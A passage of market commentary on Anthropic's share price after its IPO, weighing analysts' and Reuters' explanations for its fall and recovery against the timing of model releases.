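The analysts quoted in the first week did not attribute the share price to Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or either version of Astra. Peter Andersen, founder of Andersen Capital Management, told Reuters that "like most IPOs, it probably came in overpriced" and that the market was now finding the true value. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research saw the debut as a sign of confidence in AI as a whole and called it "really just the beginning".

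Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, came closest to making the argument about models. She thought if companies built fewer data centres, Anthropic would develop more slowly, and its future revenue and valuation would suffer. In her account, investors were paying for Anthropic's ability to keep producing better models over the coming years. They could learn much more about that ability from a shortage of computing power than from a single release.

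Reuters blamed the fall below $83 on the technology sell-off and concerns about high AI valuations, heavy spending on computing and rising interest rates. Those reasons don't fully explain the drop on the Monday, when other AI stocks rose. Reuters also noted that Facebook fell below its IPO price on its second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX after about a month. A fall like Anthropic's is therefore common enough to need no special explanation, and is a poor guide to how a stock will do later.

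Before the shares were priced, Forlini thought the November launch was critical to Anthropic's sales, because the company needed its revenue to grow faster again and customers seemed quick to move to cheaper models.

The recovery after 24 November is also hard to connect with a model. By 4 December the shares had risen 12%, adding about $180 billion to Anthropic's value. During that time Google's models overtook Anthropic's in spending on OpenRouter. Similar news about Astra had worried investors in September.
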